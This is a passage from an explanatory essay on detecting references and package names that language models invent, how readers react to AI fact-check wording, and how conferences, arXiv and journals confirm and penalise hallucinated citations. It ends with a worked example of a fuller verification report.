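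A more selective test uses the date when a package was created. Churilov counted a package name as invented if the package was created after the model wrote the name. A checker could apply a similar rule to a model that doesn't search the web, by answering "unknown" for any package created after the model's training ended. The model can't have learned about that package, so a matching name is either a coincidence or someone's deliberate choice. This test would not catch a name that an attacker registered before the training ended.

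### When invented papers gain records

Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes how an invented paper can acquire a Google Scholar record without anyone planning it. Google Scholar looks for a document matching each reference in the papers it indexes. When it can't find one, it may create a record from the reference alone, marked "[CITATION]". These records are useful for real works that exist only in print, but a fabricated reference can get one too, probably after several papers have cited it. The record then collects citations like any other.

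Tay examined one such record with 43 citations. It credits a paper to Williamson and Piattoeva, who have published together on related topics but never wrote this one. Some of the papers citing it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. If those dates are right, the reference probably began as a human error, such as confusing two similar papers, and other authors copied it without looking for the original. Language models can now produce such references much faster, and authors who find the record may cite it in good faith.

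Web search doesn't reliably expose a fabricated paper. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find one, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal that only cited it. A paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake by finding a post that had exposed it, but its answer varied with the wording of the question. A checker should therefore require a record from the publisher or a copy of the paper, and not count a citation elsewhere as evidence that the paper exists.

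OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to show only references that they can match to works they already hold, so a citation to an invented paper doesn't create a record for it. If their matching is too loose, however, they may link the invented reference to a real paper with a similar title. The real paper then gains a false citation, and anyone who follows the link finds a work that may be unrelated to the claim.

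## Reporting a result to the people who act on it

A program that deletes unconfirmed items applies the same rule to every verdict, but people are less predictable. They may ignore a correct verdict, read "unknown" as a weak yes, or punish someone because a search failed. The effect of a checker therefore depends partly on how it words its results.

### What "unsure" did to belief

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2024) tested how people respond to AI fact-checks. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Some saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's assessments, some could click to see those assessments, and some saw fact-checks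 by people.

ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, gave its assessments in prose. The researchers sorted them into three groups.

| | "True" | "Unsure" | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| False headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The study measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Seeing ChatGPT's assessments lowered it by 4.5 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines. But the human fact-checks were always right and opened with a plain statement such as "The above claim is True", whereas ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines.

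Belief in true headlines fell by 12.8 points when ChatGPT wrongly labelled them false. When its assessment of a false headline was uncertain, belief in the headline rose by 9.1 points and willingness to share it rose by 9.8. The researchers report no significant fall in belief for the 18 headlines that ChatGPT correctly labelled false.

The result for "unsure" comes from only two headlines, and the true effect on belief could be from about 2 to 16 points. The wording of ChatGPT's unsure answers may explain the effect. They often took the form "It is possible that ... but I don't have any information", and a reader could take the first half as partial confirmation.

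DeVerna and colleagues cite one study in which people took uncertain fact-checks to mean "false", and another in which a language model's expressions of uncertainty made people more accurate. The headline experiment didn't test how people react to a plain "unknown" or to a probability of 0.5. DeVerna also told PsyPost that the version of ChatGPT used in that experiment is now outdated. Anyone who designs a report should therefore test its wording on the people who will use it.

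Hiding the details behind a click has its own problem. About half the participants who had that option opened most of the fact-checks, and the rest opened only a few. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, people who opened the fact-check believed the headline 29 percentage points more often than people who didn't. The fact-checks didn't necessarily cause this, since participants chose whether to open them, and some may have done so hoping to confirm what they already believed.

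### "The available materials"

In 2025, a federal agent shot a Chicago pastor in the head with a pepper ball during a protest. Fox News reported on a video of the shooting, and a senior government official posted about it. The AI fact-checking site Factually nevertheless wrote that the claim was "not supported by the available materials supplied for review", and wrote on a second page that no credible reporting in "the provided materials" identified such a pastor. The blogger aphyr found both pages while looking for sources on the shooting.

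The site finds its own materials, although the phrase "materials supplied" suggests that somebody gave it a file to assess. A language model turns the user's question into search terms, a program runs up to three web searches, and language models write an article from the top nine pages. In this case the searches returned pages about other incidents. aphyr dismisses the disclaimer as a quibble, because choosing sources is an essential part of checking facts. The pages looked so authoritative that aphyr briefly doubted a widely reported event.

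Both statements may have been literally correct about the nine pages. A more useful report would have read "Unknown: three web searches, nine pages read, none about this event". Readers could then see how small the search was and decide whether to search again. The site listed its sources, but readers had to open them to discover that they were irrelevant. Disclosing the search is not enough if the headline verdict is still too strong, since many readers will remember only the verdict.

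### An accusation against the author

When a checker reports that a reference in a paper doesn't exist, it can harm the author's reputation, because it implies that the author cited a work nobody can have read. Reporting that a software package doesn't exist carries no such risk. The computational linguistics conference ACL calls fabricating a citation "a serious breach of ethics" and considers it equally unacceptable to let a program do it. ICLR, a machine learning conference, treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics.

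The verdict doesn't show how the reference got into the paper, however. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a dental paper that cited the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac for a work Cabanac didn't recognise. The title resembled one of Cabanac's preprints, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and gave a DOI that didn't lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said that a corrupted suggestion from ChatGPT had been included by mistake during drafting and didn't affect the conclusions. The paper's journal corrected the reference.

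People disagree about what such a mistake implies about the rest of a paper. After an analysis found at least 53 papers with hallucinated references at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Jessica (2026), in *machine learning research is not serious research*, asked whether organisers should retract such papers or let the authors correct them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv, told Nature that authors who don't check simple things may not have checked other things either. Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who study research ethics, would call invented references misconduct when the references serve as data, as in a literature review. This seems a sensible distinction, because an invented reference damages the findings of a review, whereas in an experimental paper it is good evidence of carelessness but little evidence about whether the experiment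 worked.

An author accused of citing a work that doesn't exist can answer by producing the work, which is easy for a journal article and may be hard for an old thesis. Authors whose text a detector flags as AI-written have a harder time answering, because no index records who wrote a paragraph. NeurIPS used such a detector for its 2026 position papers, rejected 178 submissions and requested evidence of substantial human work for another 123.

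### From flags to penalties

ICLR, ACL and arXiv all require a person to confirm a fabricated reference before they penalise anyone.

| | Human check | False alarms | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | At least three people per flagged paper | "Significant", no figure | Rejection, with a right to appeal |
| ACL 2026 | Chairs reviewed every flagged citation | No figure | Rejection of over 100 accepted papers |
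| arXiv | A moderator finds evidence and a section chair confirms it | No figure | One-year ban, with possible conditions afterwards |

ICLR (2026) used software that searched bibliographic databases and the web. Some false alarms occurred because authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs reviewed the flags, and the programme chairs then checked them all again. According to Naddaf and Quill, the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in the submissions and flagged 9,000, in about 1,000 manuscripts. Even if every flag had been wrong, the false alarm rate would have been only about 1.3%, but people would still have had to check thousands of references.

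The chairs declined to say how many papers they rejected for this reason. ICLR rejected 779 submissions without review for breaking rules of any kind, so at least about 220 of the flagged manuscripts were not rejected this way. The chairs must have cleared them, or the authors withdrew them first.

Naddaf and Quill report counts for a different collection, more than 4,000 publications from 2025. Morley's company, Grounded AI, ran its tool on the collection, and *Nature*'s journalists checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. The journalists found an invalid reference in 65 and cleared 22. The other 13 remained unclear, partly because some of their references were to regional journals in languages other than English. An editor who had trusted the tool's ranking would have made false accusations about at least 22 papers.

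ACL ran its check on the final versions of accepted papers, which no longer had to be anonymous. A mistake at that stage would have taken away a place that authors had already earned, and some authors may already have booked travel. The organisers later decided that the rejected papers had to go through the normal resubmission process.

Dietterich announced arXiv's penalty in May 2026. It requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check a language model's output, such as hallucinated references or leftover chatbot comments, according to 404 Media. Two people confirm each case, according to The Next Web, and authors can appeal. The original announcement required all work after the ban to pass peer review before arXiv would accept it. In July, arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that the peer-review requirement applies in "a number of cases" and typically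 ends after three papers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, so one false accusation can harm several people.

arXiv also has few people to do the checking. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026) reports that nearly 300 volunteers handle about 1,000 manuscripts a day. If each manuscript cites 40 works, a checker that wrongly flagged 5% of real references would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day, or seven per volunteer. arXiv is testing checks based on language models but considers them far from ready.

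The 2027 rules of EACL, another computational linguistics conference, go further than these three. Senior committee members verify the flags, but "any unverifiable reference" may lead to rejection and bar all the authors from submitting to the conference. Taken literally, this treats "unknown" as "does not exist", and an author who cites an obscure but real report could lose a paper. The committee will need the room for judgement that "may" leaves. Gaps in the indexes are unlikely to explain a large number of unverifiable references, however. Tay mentions a machine learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it couldn't verify 25 of the 46 references.

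Journals also differ in how they treat hallucinated references. Springer Nature withdraws submissions that contain them, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the conclusions aren't affected. One Taylor & Francis journal bars the authors from resubmitting the work. The same verdict can therefore lead to a few minutes of extra work for an author or the loss of a publication, and the checker's developers can't know which.

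### One report line in three versions

Naddaf and Quill reproduce a reference that a language model invented. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. All three are real researchers who have published together, and the DOI begins like others from that journal but doesn't resolve. In the invented reports below, it is reference 12 in a manuscript.

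A bare verdict would read "Reference 12: does not exist". An editor can act on it immediately but can't tell whether the checker searched one index or ten, and the author can't tell what to dispute.

If a system reports only a probability, such as "Reference 12: 0.02", an editor can compare it with a threshold and rank the reference against others. But the editor can't tell whether 0.02 is the probability that the paper is real or that it is fabricated, and the author can't refute the number even by producing the paper.

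A full record has six parts:

| Part | Example | What the recipient can do | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Does not exist as cited. | Act without choosing a threshold | 6 |
| Searched | DOI system, Crossref, OpenAlex, PubMed, and the journal's contents page for volume 18: no match. | Judge how much a miss means, and suggest other places to look | 16 |
| Date | 3 December 2026. | Repeat the search if the indexes may have changed | 4 |
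| Conflicts | DOI leads to no work; title is missing from volume 18. | Recognise a typing error, or check the contradiction | 12 |
| Failed lookups | Google Scholar refused the query. | Run the query again | 7 |
| Probability | 0.02 that the work exists, calibrated on this journal's submissions. | Apply a different threshold, and decide what to check first | 11 |

The word counts include the labels. At four words a second, the whole record takes 14 seconds to read, compared with about one second for the verdict alone.

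The list of searches and the conflicts are the most useful additions here because they include the journal's own contents page, which an editor can open to confirm the verdict in a minute. The failed Google Scholar query hardly matters, since the contents page is enough to decide the verdict. If the contents page had failed to load instead, the verdict should have been "unknown".

The conflicts also help an editor dismiss false alarms. Some false alarms in Tay's test arose because another version of the same study had a different title, or because an author's name was badly formatted. An editor who sees "same DOI, title differs by one word" can often clear the reference without searching.

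The probability is worth including only if somebody has tested its calibration, ideally on similar references. An editor who would accuse an author only when the probability that a reference exists is below 0.01 can then treat this one as "unknown", even though the checker's default verdict is "does not exist". If nobody has tested the calibration, leaving the probability out saves three seconds and avoids false precision.

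Reading 9,000 such records, one for each flag at ICLR, would take 35 hours, while searching for 9,000 references by hand at five minutes each would take 750. The records therefore save time if they spare the editor about one search in every 21 flags. For references that the checker has confirmed, the word "exists" and a link to the matching record are enough. Fifty full records would take almost 12 minutes to read, and an editor might start skipping them and miss the one that matters.

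The message to the author can be even shorter: "We could not find reference 12 in these five places. Please send a copy or a link." Either one would settle the matter, and this wording avoids a false accusation if the search missed the reference.
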